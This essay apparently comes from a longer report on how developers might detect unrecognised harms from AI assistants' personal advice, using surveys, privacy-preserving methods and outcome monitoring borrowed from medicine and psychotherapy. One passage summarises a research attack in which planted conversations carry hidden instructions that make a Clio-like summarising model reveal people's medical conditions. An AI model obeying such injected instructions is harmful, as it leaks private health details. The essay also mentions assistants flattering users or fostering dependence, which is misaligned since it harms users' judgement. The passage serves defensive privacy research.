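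Self-blame should be easier to find on a forum for people who want to stop using chatbots. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers, although their percentages imply that they classified only about 1,185. The largest of their five broad groups, at 39 percent, was "self-regulation difficulties", which includes addiction, relapse and attempts to cope. That name describes the problem as the user's lack of control, so a post that says "I have no discipline" fits the group whether or not the app was designed to keep people talking.

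In one forum post, a user who had depended on a chatbot for about a year described intense guilt and shame after a distressing reply. Zhu and colleagues assigned each post one main theme and classified this one under mental-health harms. To measure self-blame on such a forum, researchers would need to label blame separately from topic. Even then, they would be studying only people who had recognised a problem and were willing to discuss it with strangers.

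### What a search of logs misses

Much of the damage happens outside the chat. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such episodes. Some described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. A chat log contains these harms only if the user comes back and mentions them.

Researchers can also remove evidence when they prepare logs. When a ChatGPT user edits and resends an earlier message, ChatGPT saves the new version as a separate branch. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each conversation, which is reasonable for studying delusions. But someone who thinks "I asked that badly" is quite likely to edit the question. A developer looking for self-blame should keep all the branches, since repeated edits may show a user blaming themselves for a bad answer.

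Every classifier also reflects its author's idea of harm. If the author thinks firm boundaries are always healthy, the classifier will classify Anna's draft as good advice and her lost friendship as progress. A second model with the same instructions will make the same mistake. It would help to have people with different views label the same conversations and to publish the cases they disagree about.

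Privacy rules can prevent a developer from linking conversations that reveal a harm only when read together. Anthropic tells users that Clio's insights focus on broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior". Under that rule, nobody could connect Anna's request for a draft with her remark about it months later. The first conversation would look harmless, and the second might not mention the assistant. This limit is a matter of policy, since Anthropic can trace results to accounts when it investigates misuse. A developer could ask volunteers for permission to link their conversations.

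For these reasons, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened. Tamkin and colleagues likewise say that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent.

### Objections to searching private conversations

Many people tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell a friend, and they may find it invasive for a company to search those conversations, even to help them. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio could erode trust. They publish how it works, keep private details out of the results, limit who can see those results, and have consulted experts on privacy and civil liberties. These measures are a good defence of a report that several hundred people regretted a message, but a weaker one of searches that staff can trace to accounts. Developers should tell users plainly that they do both.

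A more technical objection is that summaries can leak private information. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. They write fake conversations that resemble the target's, just enough to reach the minimum group size, and hide instructions in them telling the summarising model to reveal the medical details. In up to 65 percent of cases, the attacker could then read the illness in the summary, and was almost never wrong.

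Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. An outside audit during its 2026 pilot failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover attackers who plant conversations, and that sharing summaries with outsiders gives people a reason to attempt such an attack. They also found that fewer conversations were vulnerable when Clio analysed more at once.

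The attack works only if the attacker can see the summaries, so it is mainly a reason not to publish detailed ones. A developer could keep the detailed summaries inside the company and publish only counts and broad descriptions, but that would make it harder for outsiders to check the work. Some systems offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Annamalai and colleagues consider safer than a series of filters.

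False alarms create another problem if the developer wants to contact the people it finds. If it used the first classifier in the base-rate example, about 22 of every 23 messages saying "we may have given you bad advice" would go to someone with no such problem. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't take automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone, and the same caution makes sense here. But to check the flags properly, people must read some private conversations, which Clio was built to avoid. The developer can reduce the intrusion by checking only a sample, removing names first, and using conversations from people who have agreed to it. Those who agree may differ from those who don't, particularly if they are less ashamed of what happened.

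## Asking users without asking who was at fault

A conversation log can't show how Anna's friend reacted, but Anna knows. She would still say no if the developer asked whether its assistant had ever harmed her, because a yes would mean the assistant was responsible. Her answer would look the same in the results as one from someone whose friendships are fine.

It works better to ask users what happened before asking what caused it. An interviewer could ask whether anyone close to Anna has stopped speaking to her in the past three months, whether she had sent that person a difficult message, and where she got help with the wording. Anna can answer these questions truthfully even if she blames only herself. An analyst can then consider whether the assistant contributed, treating her opinion as one piece of evidence.

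Medical researchers often name the suspected cause in their first question. In *Identifying Adverse Drug Events in Older Community-Dwelling Patients*, the phone interviews opened with a question about "side effects, unwanted reactions, or other problems from medications" in the past six months. A patient who blames her dizziness on old age has no reason to mention it in reply.

### What people report when they see a list

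Clinical trials provide some of the best evidence on wording, because researchers can randomly assign patients to different questions. Bent, Padula and Avins (2006) did this in *Better ways to question patients about adverse medical events*, with 214 men taking a placebo in a study of prostate treatment. One group answered a general open question about side effects, another an open question with more explanation, and the third went through a checklist of common symptoms.

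The two open questions produced 11 and 14 reports, while the checklist produced 238. In the checklist group, 77 percent of the men reported at least one problem, compared with 14 and 13 percent in the other two groups.

*Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies that compared ways of asking participants about adverse effects. In comparisons between separate groups where a ratio could be calculated, people asked an open question were 12 to 64 percent as likely to report anything as people given a checklist. Rewording the open question doesn't seem to help much, since neither of the two studies that tried different versions found a difference.

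The same person can also answer the two formats differently. *Concordance in Patient Reported Measures of Opioid-Related Side Effects* (Abouzaid, Benson and colleagues, 2010) looked at 182 patients taking the painkiller oxycodone who had filled in both an open text box and a list of 14 symptoms. Of these patients, 54 percent named a side effect in the box, and 99 percent ticked at least one on the list. These are interim figures from a pharmaceutical company's conference abstract, but they fit the pattern in the review.

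The objection that lists collect trivia has some merit. Six of the ten studies that examined the point found that patients were more likely to volunteer severe or bothersome events. In one study of children's psychiatric drugs, 31 percent of the events reported in answer to an open question led a clinician to act, compared with 12 to 15 percent of those from more detailed questioning.

But open questions miss serious events too. In another study that Allen and colleagues reviewed, 61 percent of the severe or very severe events were reported only on the checklist. Even a checklist can miss problems when the subject is embarrassing. In a trial of the antidepressant clomipramine, 36 percent of the patients who told an interviewer that the drug had caused them sexual problems had not said so on the checklist, and some patients had been secretly lowering their dose.

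Allen and colleagues conclude that the two formats may complement each other. A developer could begin with an open question, such as "Has anything gone badly for you in the past three months?", and then show a list. People could mention harms missing from the list, and the list would remind them of others they had forgotten.

*Using Cognitive Probes in a Telephone Survey* (Clarridge, Weissman and colleagues, 2010) is the study closest to Anna's situation. Interviewers spoke with 2,582 people roughly nine months after a hospital stay in Massachusetts. They first asked about suspected causes, for example whether patients had had any complications as a result of their surgery. Then they asked about 11 conditions, such as infection, nerve damage and uncontrolled bleeding, without suggesting a cause. Physicians reviewed the answers and removed duplicates, weak reports and anything the underlying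 illness probably explained.

Patients reported 540 events in response to the questions about causes and another 300 in response to the list of conditions. The difference was largest for surgery. Patients reported 141 complications when asked directly about surgery, and in the later questions they traced another 151 to an operation. Of those 151, 49 were nerve damage. Evidently a patient can know that a numb hand dates from an operation and still not think of it as a complication.

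Clarridge and colleagues always asked the questions in the same order, so some of the extra reports may have come from patients having more time to remember. Once these patients had mentioned an event, they were willing to connect it with their treatment. Anna might not make such a connection, so a survey also has to ask what she did before the loss.

### Separating the event from its cause

Every man in the prostate study was taking a placebo, so no drug caused any of the 238 problems on the checklists. Most people have a headache or a bad night's sleep at some point in a month. The University of Oxford cites an analysis in which about half of 250,000 trial patients on placebo pills reported side effects. Some of them may have felt worse because they expected to, which researchers call a nocebo effect.

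Asking users about a list of losses would also turn up many friendships that ended for reasons unrelated to an assistant. Asking about events finds people whom a direct question misses, but it counts all bad events, and the product caused only some of them.

A German survey of psychotherapy patients offers a model for asking about harm separately from its cause. *Negative effects of psychotherapy* (Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues, 2021) drew on random national samples of 5,562 adults, of whom 244 had been in therapy in the past six years and agreed to a phone interview. The interviewer asked about 20 unpleasant experiences, such as sleeping badly, feeling ashamed or losing hope. For each one, patients said whether it had happened, then how much it had bothered them, and finally whether the treatment or something else had caused it.

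Of the patients, 83.2 percent had had at least one of these experiences, and 56.6 percent attributed at least one to the treatment. The most common was the return of unpleasant memories, which 57.8 percent reported. About two-thirds of that group attributed it to therapy.

The difference between the two figures, 26.6 percent of the patients, includes anyone who slept badly because of a new baby, as well as patients whose sessions really did keep them awake but who blamed their own weakness. The interview offered only "other reasons" as the alternative to "treatment", so the answers can't be used to separate these cases or to show how many patients therapy harmed without their recognizing it.

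The subtraction can also miss cases. A patient who attributed bad memories to therapy is counted in the 56.6 percent, even if therapy also made him hopeless and he blames himself for that. And some patients will have blamed therapy for things it didn't cause. The true share with a hidden harm could therefore be above or below 26.6 percent, and researchers need a comparison group, not just patients' opinions, to find it. Some of the 20 experiences are also a normal part of treatment, such as revisiting bad memories, which a patient may have to do to recover.

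On average, 89 percent of patients in the German survey agreed with each positive statement about working with their therapist. Patients who attributed more negative effects to treatment tended to rate the relationship lower, but the correlation was only moderate, at −0.38. Patients can therefore be satisfied with their therapist and still attribute many negative effects to treatment.

A much larger survey in England and Wales, which Strauss and colleagues cite, asked patients about "lasting bad effects from the treatment", and 5.2 percent reported some. To report one, a patient must decide that the effect was bad, that it lasted, and that the treatment caused it. The gap between 5.2 and 56.6 percent isn't due only to attribution, because a week of bad sleep would count in Germany but not in England and Wales. A developer should therefore publish the question next to any such percentage.

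### How crime surveys find victims who never complained

Police records have the same gap as a developer's complaint inbox, since they mostly contain crimes that somebody chose to report. Governments have dealt with this by asking random samples of the public what has happened to them. Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask, for instance, whether anyone has tricked the person out of money or goods. They collect the details, and trained coders later decide whether the event was a crime and which one, so the victim doesn't need to know what legally counts as fraud.

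Fraud is a useful comparison because victims often feel foolish for handing over the money themselves. The Office for National Statistics has estimated that victims report fewer than one in seven frauds to the police or the national fraud-reporting service. In the United States, *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used FTC surveys and found that only 4.8 percent of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer disputes. If so few fraud victims complain to an agency, it is not surprising that the FTC received only 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year.

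Research on sexual violence supports describing events instead of naming them. For *The Sexual Victimization of College Women*, Fisher, Cullen and Turner (2000) asked 4,446 American women in college about specific acts in explicit language. A parallel survey of 4,432 used wording based on the national crime survey, which relied more on respondents to recognise an attack as a crime. In the first survey, 1.7 percent of the women reported an incident that the researchers classified as a completed rape, compared with 0.16 percent in the second.

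The researchers also asked the women in the first survey whether they considered the incident a rape. In almost half of the incidents that met the definition, the woman said it was not. Fisher and colleagues suggested possible reasons, including embarrassment, uncertainty about the legal definition, and other people blaming the victim. These crimes are far graver than anything that happened to Anna, but AI users can likewise describe an event accurately and reject the name that a researcher would give it.

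Crime surveys still miss some victims. In a 1970s test in San Jose, California, interviewers questioned people whom the police already knew to be victims, without telling them why they had been chosen. About three-quarters mentioned the crime, but only around a fifth did when the offender was a relative. A developer can run a similar check by including in its survey some users who have described a loss in a support ticket or a chat, provided they have agreed to take part in research. If only half of them mention the loss, the survey is probably missing many similar losses among other users.

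### Protecting people who are embarrassed

Some people know what happened but would rather not tell an interviewer. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, lets them answer without the interviewer knowing for certain what is true of them. In a later version, each person secretly rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. Anyone who rolls a one must say yes, anyone who rolls a six must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. The interviewer can't tell whether a person said yes because it was true or because they rolled a one.

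The researcher can still work out the overall share, because the die forces a yes from about one person in six and a truthful answer from four in six:

share who say yes = 1/6 + (2/3 × true share)

true share = (share who say yes − 1/6) ÷ 2/3

Suppose 1,200 users answer the question "Have you lost touch with someone after sending them a message that an AI assistant wrote?", and 320 say yes. About 200 of those yeses will have come from people who rolled a one. That leaves 120 truthful yeses among the 800 or so people who rolled a two, three, four or five, so the estimate is 15 percent.

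This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,200 people, the range allowing for the margin of error is about 11 to 19 percent. Honest answers to a direct question would narrow it to 13 to 17 percent, and the researcher would need roughly 3.5 times as many people to match that precision. Some people also break the rules and say no after rolling a one because they don't want to look guilty, which makes the estimate too low.

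In a list experiment, which needs no die, a random half of the sample sees four harmless statements, such as "I bought a plant", and says how many are true, but not which. The other half sees the same four plus the embarrassing one. If the first half averages 1.90 true statements and the second half 2.05, the difference of 0.15 implies that the embarrassing statement is true of 15 percent of people.

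Both methods protect people who would otherwise hide the truth, but neither changes what people sincerely believe. If the question is "Has an AI assistant's advice harmed you?" and Anna rolls a three, she will say no and mean it. A randomised-response survey with that wording would underestimate harm for the same reason an ordinary survey would, and the mathematics might make the estimate look more rigorous than it is.

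They can help with a question about an event, like the one about losing touch. But the researcher never learns who had the experience, so can't ask those people what the message said or whom they blame. For most surveys of assistant users, it is simpler to let people answer in private and keep their names separate from their answers.

### What recent surveys have asked about AI

Several large surveys in 2025 and 2026 came close to asking whether AI had harmed people, but most left respondents to judge the cause. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and asked chatbot users whether chatbots helped or hurt various parts of their lives. Of all adults surveyed, 7 percent said chatbots hurt their relationships, 6 percent said they helped, and 35 percent said neither.

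Only 49 percent of adults use chatbots, so the 7 percent is about one user in seven. To be counted, they had to blame the chatbot at least in part. Anna would probably be among the 35 percent. The question also covers someone whose husband complains that she is always on her phone, which is a different problem from bad advice.

An earlier US survey seems to have asked about harm even more directly. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites it as finding that 70 percent of users said ChatGPT was helpful and 10 percent said following its guidance had harmed them. This is evidence that users who recognise harm aren't extremely rare, but the 10 percent probably leaves out most people who blamed themselves or noticed nothing.

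Asking users whether a chatbot was useful reveals even less. Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026). Anna would also have called her draft helpful, at least until the friend replied.

The survey with the most promising wording is also about health. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports on a survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 11 percent said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. These people had spotted the danger, and many presumably ignored the advice. The people most at risk are those who mistook bad advice for good, and they would have answered no.

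But 14 percent said information or advice from AI had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. Someone can say yes to this without thinking anything went wrong. Some will have avoided an unnecessary appointment, and others may have left a serious illness untreated. A follow-up question about what happened to the symptom, and whether the person later needed treatment for it, would help distinguish the two groups.

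Respondents sometimes can't know the answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) asked 3,513 people in the UK about scams, deepfakes, false information and abusive content online that AI might have generated. Two-thirds had come across at least one of these a few times or more. For each type, at least 20 percent were unsure whether what they had seen came from AI. That uncertainty is relevant here even though these harms don't come from assistants. The survey also left out questions about personal experience of AI in decisions such as loan applications, because people would probably struggle to say whether they had any.

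### A questionnaire for people who use assistants

The following questionnaire applies the rule to advice about personal matters. It is a draft and still needs to be tested.

| | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Since 1 September, have you done any of these: sent a difficult message to someone close to you, made a decision about your health, made a big decision about money, made a big decision about work or study? | Finds people who acted, whatever advice they had |
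| 2 | Since then, has any of these happened: a relationship got better, a relationship got worse or ended, you saved money, you lost money, your health improved, your health got worse, something else important, none of these? | Records events, good and bad, without a cause |
| 3 | How much has this affected you, and is it still going on? | Separates a bad evening from a lasting loss |
| 4 | Before you acted, where did you get advice or help with wording: a friend or relative, a professional, a website, an AI assistant, somewhere else, nowhere? | Brings in the assistant as one source among several |
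| 5 | What did you do with that help: used it as it was, changed it, did something different? | Shows whether the product could have contributed |
| 6 | Whom have you told about how it turned out: friends or family, a professional, a company, a regulator, people online, nobody? | Shows which cases ever reached a reporting system |
| 7 | Which of these do you think played a part: something you did, something another person did, the advice you got, bad luck, it would have happened anyway, don't know? (Choose all that apply.) | Measures self-blame, after everything else |
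| 8 | Think of one adult you are close to. Has anything in question 2 happened to them since 1 September, and did they use an AI assistant for advice beforehand? | Finds some harms that the person concerned has not recognised |

Anna would tick the difficult message, the relationship that ended, the assistant, and "used it as it was". At question 7 she would choose "something you did". Her answers to questions 1 to 5 are enough to flag her case for review, and her answer to question 7 shows that she blames herself. With her permission, a researcher could then read the conversation.

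Question 8 is there because relatives and friends may notice what the user doesn't. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, relatives and friends mentioned the affected person's loss of insight 38 percentage points more often than the person did. Answers to question 8 belong in a separate tally because Anna and her sister might both describe the same lost friendship. The sister may also not know that an assistant was involved.

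#### Whom to ask

A developer can randomly sample accounts used to ask for personal advice in September and invite their owners to take a survey in December. This is efficient because everyone invited has used the product in the relevant way. But it leaves out anyone who has closed their account or never signed in, and an email from an AI company makes it obvious what the survey is about.

A random sample of the general population avoids these problems, and researchers can truthfully invite people to a survey about recent decisions and how they turned out. The Ada Lovelace Institute used a panel that a research organisation had originally picked at random. Of the 5,650 people it invited, 62 percent took part, including 222 who answered by phone because they don't use the internet or preferred to talk.

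The drawback is the cost of a large enough sample. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 10 percent of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, so a sample of 5,000 adults would include about 500 such users. If 3 percent of those users had lost a friend after following an assistant's advice, there would be only 15 cases, too few for a precise estimate. A developer with enough money could use both frames and compare the results.

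#### Recall

Three months is a compromise. Over a shorter period, too few people will have had a serious loss, and the question could miss people like Anna, who needed a month to accept that the friendship was over. People forget if the period is longer. One study in the review by Allen and colleagues found that asking patients about the past three months was no worse than asking about the past four weeks at identifying those who had had a drug side effect.

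People also misdate events, and they often remember an important one as more recent than it was, so they report it in the period the interviewer asked about. Survey researchers call this telescoping. Asking about the time since a fixed date, such as 1 September, helps, and a memorable date, such as the start of the school year, helps more. If the person allows it, researchers can use conversation logs to confirm when they asked for advice. Somebody who sent the message last week may not know yet how things will turn out, so the researcher has to leave recent cases open or ask again later.

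#### Non-response

People who are ashamed of what happened may ignore the invitation, and the survey data would then be missing not at random, as thumbs ratings are. Even good surveys miss many people. About 65 percent of the eligible patients in Germany agreed to an interview, and between 53 and 60 percent of the hospital patients in Massachusetts completed one. An emailed link from a technology company would probably get a much lower response rate.

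Weighting the answers by age and sex has the same limit as reweighting ratings. A developer can learn more by phoning a random sample of the people who didn't respond, offering to pay them for their time, and asking only questions 1, 2 and 4. If they report twice as many losses as the people who replied right away, the main figure is too low. The developer should publish the response rate and the number of people it invited in any case.

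#### Leading wording

Words such as "harm", "victim", "mistake" and "because of" suggest a cause or fault, and so can the title, the introduction and the sponsor's name. In one drug study in Allen and colleagues' review, the researchers suspected that patients left out problems with mood and thinking because the phrase introducing an open question made them think it didn't cover those problems. An introduction about "your experience with AI" could similarly lead Anna to leave out the friendship.

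Wording can also lead respondents to overreport harm. If every option in question 2 were bad, they might search their memories for something to complain about or guess that the researchers wanted bad news, so the list includes improvements. Before the survey begins, a dozen people should answer it aloud while an interviewer listens for misunderstandings.

A developer can also test whether the order of the questions matters for its own users by giving a random half of the sample the questionnaire above and asking the other half only whether an assistant's advice had harmed them. Suppose 2 percent of the second half say yes. In the first half, 6 percent report a loss after using an assistant's advice: 2 percent who say the advice played a part and 4 percent who don't. The direct question would then be finding about as many people as already blame the advice, and missing the other 4 percent.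 Some of that 4 percent would have lost the friend, the money or the job anyway.

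## Following users over time, as psychotherapy clinics follow patients

A survey about the past three months relies on memory, so it works best for distinct events like a lost friendship. Someone who sleeps a little worse each week, or slowly stops trusting their own decisions, may not remember how things were three months earlier. Psychotherapists have the same difficulty with patients who gradually get worse, so some clinics give every patient the same short questionnaire at every session.

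### What patients don't tell their therapists

Patients keep a good deal from the people who treat them, so a therapist who sees someone for weeks and asks how they are doing may still not hear about a problem. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports two online surveys of Americans, many of whom had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Among those who had, 40 percent in one survey and 47.5 percent in the other had withheld at least one of these experiences from a clinician. About seven in ten of those who withheld something said they were embarrassed, and more than half said they didn't want to be judged or lectured.

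Those surveys covered patients in general, but people in therapy hide things too. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, mainly being hospitalized against their will, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

Patients also hold back criticism of the therapy itself. According to research reviewed in *Exploring negative experiences in psychotherapy using an NLP approach* (Steinbrenner, Lalk and colleagues, 2025), some fear upsetting the therapist and others can't put a vague discontent into words. Many remain reluctant even when the therapist invites criticism. A few pretend to be improving. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of TikTok posts, describes a video by a girl who lies to her therapist "so she thinks I'm getting better".

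Patients' satisfaction is weak evidence that therapy is helping them. Steinbrenner and colleagues cite studies in which some patients who had not improved were still content with their therapy, and in which patients' own judgments didn't always match measures of clinical change. Staying in therapy is weak evidence too. According to *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, treatment can continue without progress because patients feel supported or fear getting worse if they stop, and because therapists don't want to disappoint them. For much the same reasons, Anna's thumbs-up and continued use of the assistant are weak evidence that it is helping her.

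For a long time, researchers rarely checked whether psychotherapy harmed patients. *Influencing Factors and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Side Effects in Psychotherapy* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 132 randomised trials, of which only 21 percent had monitored harm. Clinicians were taught little about it either. In a survey of 74 Swedish clinicians, reported in *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Bystedt, Rozental and colleagues, 2014), only eight said their basic training had covered negative effects, although 55 had seen such effects in practice. One clinician noted that a patient whose therapy achieves nothing may conclude "it's my own fault".

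### Could therapists predict who would get worse?

Hannan and colleagues tested this in 2005. Lambert describes the study, which came from his own research programme, in *Presidential address*. For three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, predicted after each session whether the client would finish therapy worse off than at the start. They knew the study's purpose, which questionnaire would measure the outcome, and that about 8 percent of clients would probably get worse.

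The therapists predicted that three of 550 clients would get worse. Forty did, including only one of the three they had predicted.

The therapists were right about 509 of the 550 clients, or 93 percent, but they would have been right about 510 if they had predicted that nobody would get worse. A harm detector that a developer advertises as "93 percent accurate" may likewise be no more useful than one that never reports harm.

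The therapists correctly noted that 16 clients were worse at a particular session than when they began, but they didn't take this as a warning about how the therapy would end. A statistical alarm based on the clients' questionnaires identified 77 percent of those who got worse, along with many who didn't. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), the original study, reports higher figures in its abstract, 85 percent by the third session and 100 percent by the end of treatment. Lambert's 77 percent covers only the three weeks in which the therapists were making predictions.

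The comparison favoured the alarm, as Lambert acknowledges, because the same questionnaire both triggered it and defined who had got worse. A therapist may notice things that the questionnaire leaves out. Still, missing 39 of 40 is a poor result for people who knew the questionnaire and the expected rate. Bystedt and colleagues cite another study, by Hatfield and colleagues, in which clinicians recognised only 21 percent of the cases where a patient had deteriorated.

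### How routine outcome monitoring works

Routine outcome monitoring is the practice of following psychotherapy patients with regular questionnaires. Lambert's version starts with the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), which patients fill in before each session. It takes five to ten minutes and covers symptoms (mainly of anxiety and depression), relationships, work or school, and quality of life. A higher score is worse. People in the general population average about 45, and a score of 64 or more falls in the range typical of patients.

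Software then compares the score with an expected course. Lambert's group built these expected courses from the records of 11,492 earlier patients, sorting them into 50 groups by their first score and modelling how scores in each group changed from session to session. The software therefore compares a new patient who starts at 90 with earlier patients who started at around 90, some of whom will have had a bad week or two on the way to recovery.

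If the patient is doing much worse than expected, the therapist gets an alert. The alert is red when the score is among the worst 10 percent for similar patients at that session, and yellow when it is in the worst 15 percent but not the worst 10. A patient whose score hasn't changed can trigger an alert if similar patients would have improved a lot by then.

In the last step, the therapist reviews the treatment with the patient and may change it. Some systems give the therapist a decision tree and further questionnaires to help find what is hindering progress. The cause may lie outside the therapy. *Why do patients go off track?* found that suicidality, motivation and life events predicted who would get worse in the following sessions, while the patient's relationship with the therapist did not.

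In Lambert's studies, the alarm typically flagged 88 percent of the patients who ended up worse, but only about one in five flagged patients ended up worse. A clinic can tolerate this many false alarms because each one leads to little more than a conversation that the patient was about to have anyway.

### When is a change more than noise?

Nobody answers a questionnaire in exactly the same way twice, so a slightly worse score may mean nothing. Reliable change is a change too large to put down to the questionnaire's ordinary measurement error. The usual formula comes from Jacobson and Truax:

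reliable change index = (later score − first score) ÷ S

S = √2 × SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between people. The reliability, r, measures how consistent the questionnaire is, on a scale from 0 to 1. S is the typical difference between two scores from someone who hasn't changed. A change counts as reliable if its index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because measurement error alone would produce an index that far from zero only about 5 percent of the time.

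For the OQ-45, SD is about 19 and r is 0.93, so S is about 7.1 points. If a patient's score rises from 70 to 86, the index is 16 ÷ 7.1, or 2.25, and the patient has reliably got worse. A rise from 70 to 80 would give an index of 1.4, which could easily be noise. The cut-off is 1.96 × 7.1, or about 14 points, which is the one Lambert uses.

The cut-off depends on which measure of reliability is used. The figure of 0.93 describes how well a patient's answers to different questions agree at one sitting. Lambert also gives a reliability of 0.84 for people who were not in treatment and filled in the questionnaire twice. With that figure, the cut-off rises to 21 points, and the patient who went from 70 to 86 no longer counts as having reliably declined. A developer that reports how many users "reliably declined" should therefore say which reliability it used. Even a reliable change may not matter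 much to the person.

### Whether the feedback helps patients

Detecting a decline does not guarantee that it will be reversed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems*, by Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, pooled randomised trials that compared treatment with and without this feedback. Patients treated with feedback did better by 0.14 standard deviations, which would be less than 3 points on the OQ-45. For patients who were not on track, the benefit was 0.29 standard deviations, or between 5 and 6 points.

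*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) is a broader analysis that combined 58 studies, not all of them randomised, with 21,699 patients. The overall benefit of feedback was 0.15 standard deviations, similar to that in the analysis above. The benefit for patients not on track was 0.17, smaller than in that analysis. With feedback, 20.9 percent of patients dropped out, against 24.5 percent without it. The share who got worse was 4.6 percent with feedback and 5.4 percent without, but that difference could be due to chance.

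Even these modest estimates may be too high. Most studies measured success with the same questionnaire they used for feedback, and patients who discuss a form with their therapist every week may learn to give more cheerful answers. Where researchers used a separate outcome measure, the benefit was only 0.08. Effects were also somewhat larger when a developer of the feedback system co-wrote the study, though this too could be chance. Therapists also don't always look at the reports. In one Dutch trial, only half the therapists actively used the feedback, and only their patients benefited from it.

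Patients do better when the therapist has guidance on what to do. Lambert reports that 20 percent of patients with an alert finished therapy worse off when the therapist never saw the alert, compared with 15 percent when the therapist saw it and 8 percent when the therapist also had the decision tree and extra questionnaires. Four of the five studies behind these figures took place in one clinic, with Lambert's own system, but de Jong and colleagues found the same pattern across studies. For patients not on track, systems with such tools had an effect of 0.36, compared with 0.04 for systems that only showed the raw scores. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) adds that a warning without instructions can be demoralising, and that few practitioners have adopted monitoring at all.

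Decision trees can't fix two gaps. A patient who lies to her therapist can also lie on a form the therapist will read, and the form may cover the wrong things. *Deterioration in mental health*, a study of how patients describe getting worse, concludes that symptom scales alone can't capture lost functioning or the overwhelming sense of depletion.

### A version for people who use assistants

The developer could invite a random sample of adults who have just begun asking its assistant for advice about relationships, health or money. Recruiting them this early matters because if Anna joined after losing her friend, her first answers would already be low, and her later ones might look like a recovery.

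Most users aren't ill, so a full psychiatric questionnaire would be excessive. A few questions about ordinary life that don't mention the assistant should be enough. The questions below are a draft.

| Measure | Question | What would prompt a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | On how many of the past seven nights did you sleep badly? | A lasting increase |
| Money | Since the last check, have you lost money you didn't expect to lose? How much did it matter? | A loss that mattered a lot |
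| Contact with others | How many friends or relatives did you talk to properly in the past week? Has anyone close to you stopped speaking to you? | A lasting fall, or a yes |
| Confidence in one's own judgement | From 0 to 10, how confident would you feel making an important personal decision without asking anyone? | A large change in either direction |

Alerts should cover both falls and rises in a user's confidence, because either can be a sign that the assistant is doing harm. Someone who asks it about everything may stop trusting themselves, and someone it flatters may become sure of something false.

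Anna's case shows why the list includes events as well as scales. After the quarrel she talks to four people a week instead of five, and her confidence drops from 7 to 5. If the confidence scale had a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.75, only a change of 3 points or more would be reliable, so her drop would be treated as measurement error. She would be noticed because she answered yes when asked whether anyone had stopped speaking to her.

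Research on psychiatric patients who report symptoms by phone or online is the best guide to how often to question users. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* (Machleid, Michnevich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 such studies. In the 38 that reported completion rates, participants completed an average of 74.5 percent of the entries. They completed fewer when the prompts came more often each day, but not when each prompt contained more questions. This suggests asking several questions at once but doing so rarely, perhaps monthly for six months. People with a diagnosis and a clinician have more reason to reply than someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, so a developer should expect a lower completion rate.

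Frequent checks also produce false alerts. Suppose 10,000 users answer three scales at each of six monthly checks, and nobody's life changes. Measurement error would make about 2.5 percent of the 180,000 comparisons with the first answers look like reliable worsening, producing about 4,500 false alerts. Sending an alert only if the decline persists a month later would remove many of them, but a serious loss of money or a mention of suicide should trigger an alert immediately. Once a few thousand people have taken part, the developer can also calculate an expected course for users who started out alike.

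#### Who acts on an alert

In a clinic, the alert goes to a therapist who knows the patient and will see them next week, but an assistant's user has nobody in that role. The assistant is a bad substitute because it may have contributed to the problem, and a user who depends on it will tend to accept its explanation.

It would be better for an outside team, such as a university clinic, to hold users' answers and respond to them. The team could first show a user how their answers have changed and ask what has been happening. If the user wants to talk, a trained person could phone to discuss what they did, what advice they had and what might help now. With the user's permission, the team could then read the relevant conversations and judge whether the assistant played a part. The developer would receive counts and anonymised descriptions and be responsible for changing the product. If nobody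 will pay for the phone calls, the developer should present the project as research and not promise anyone help.

### Dropout, surveillance and decline from other causes

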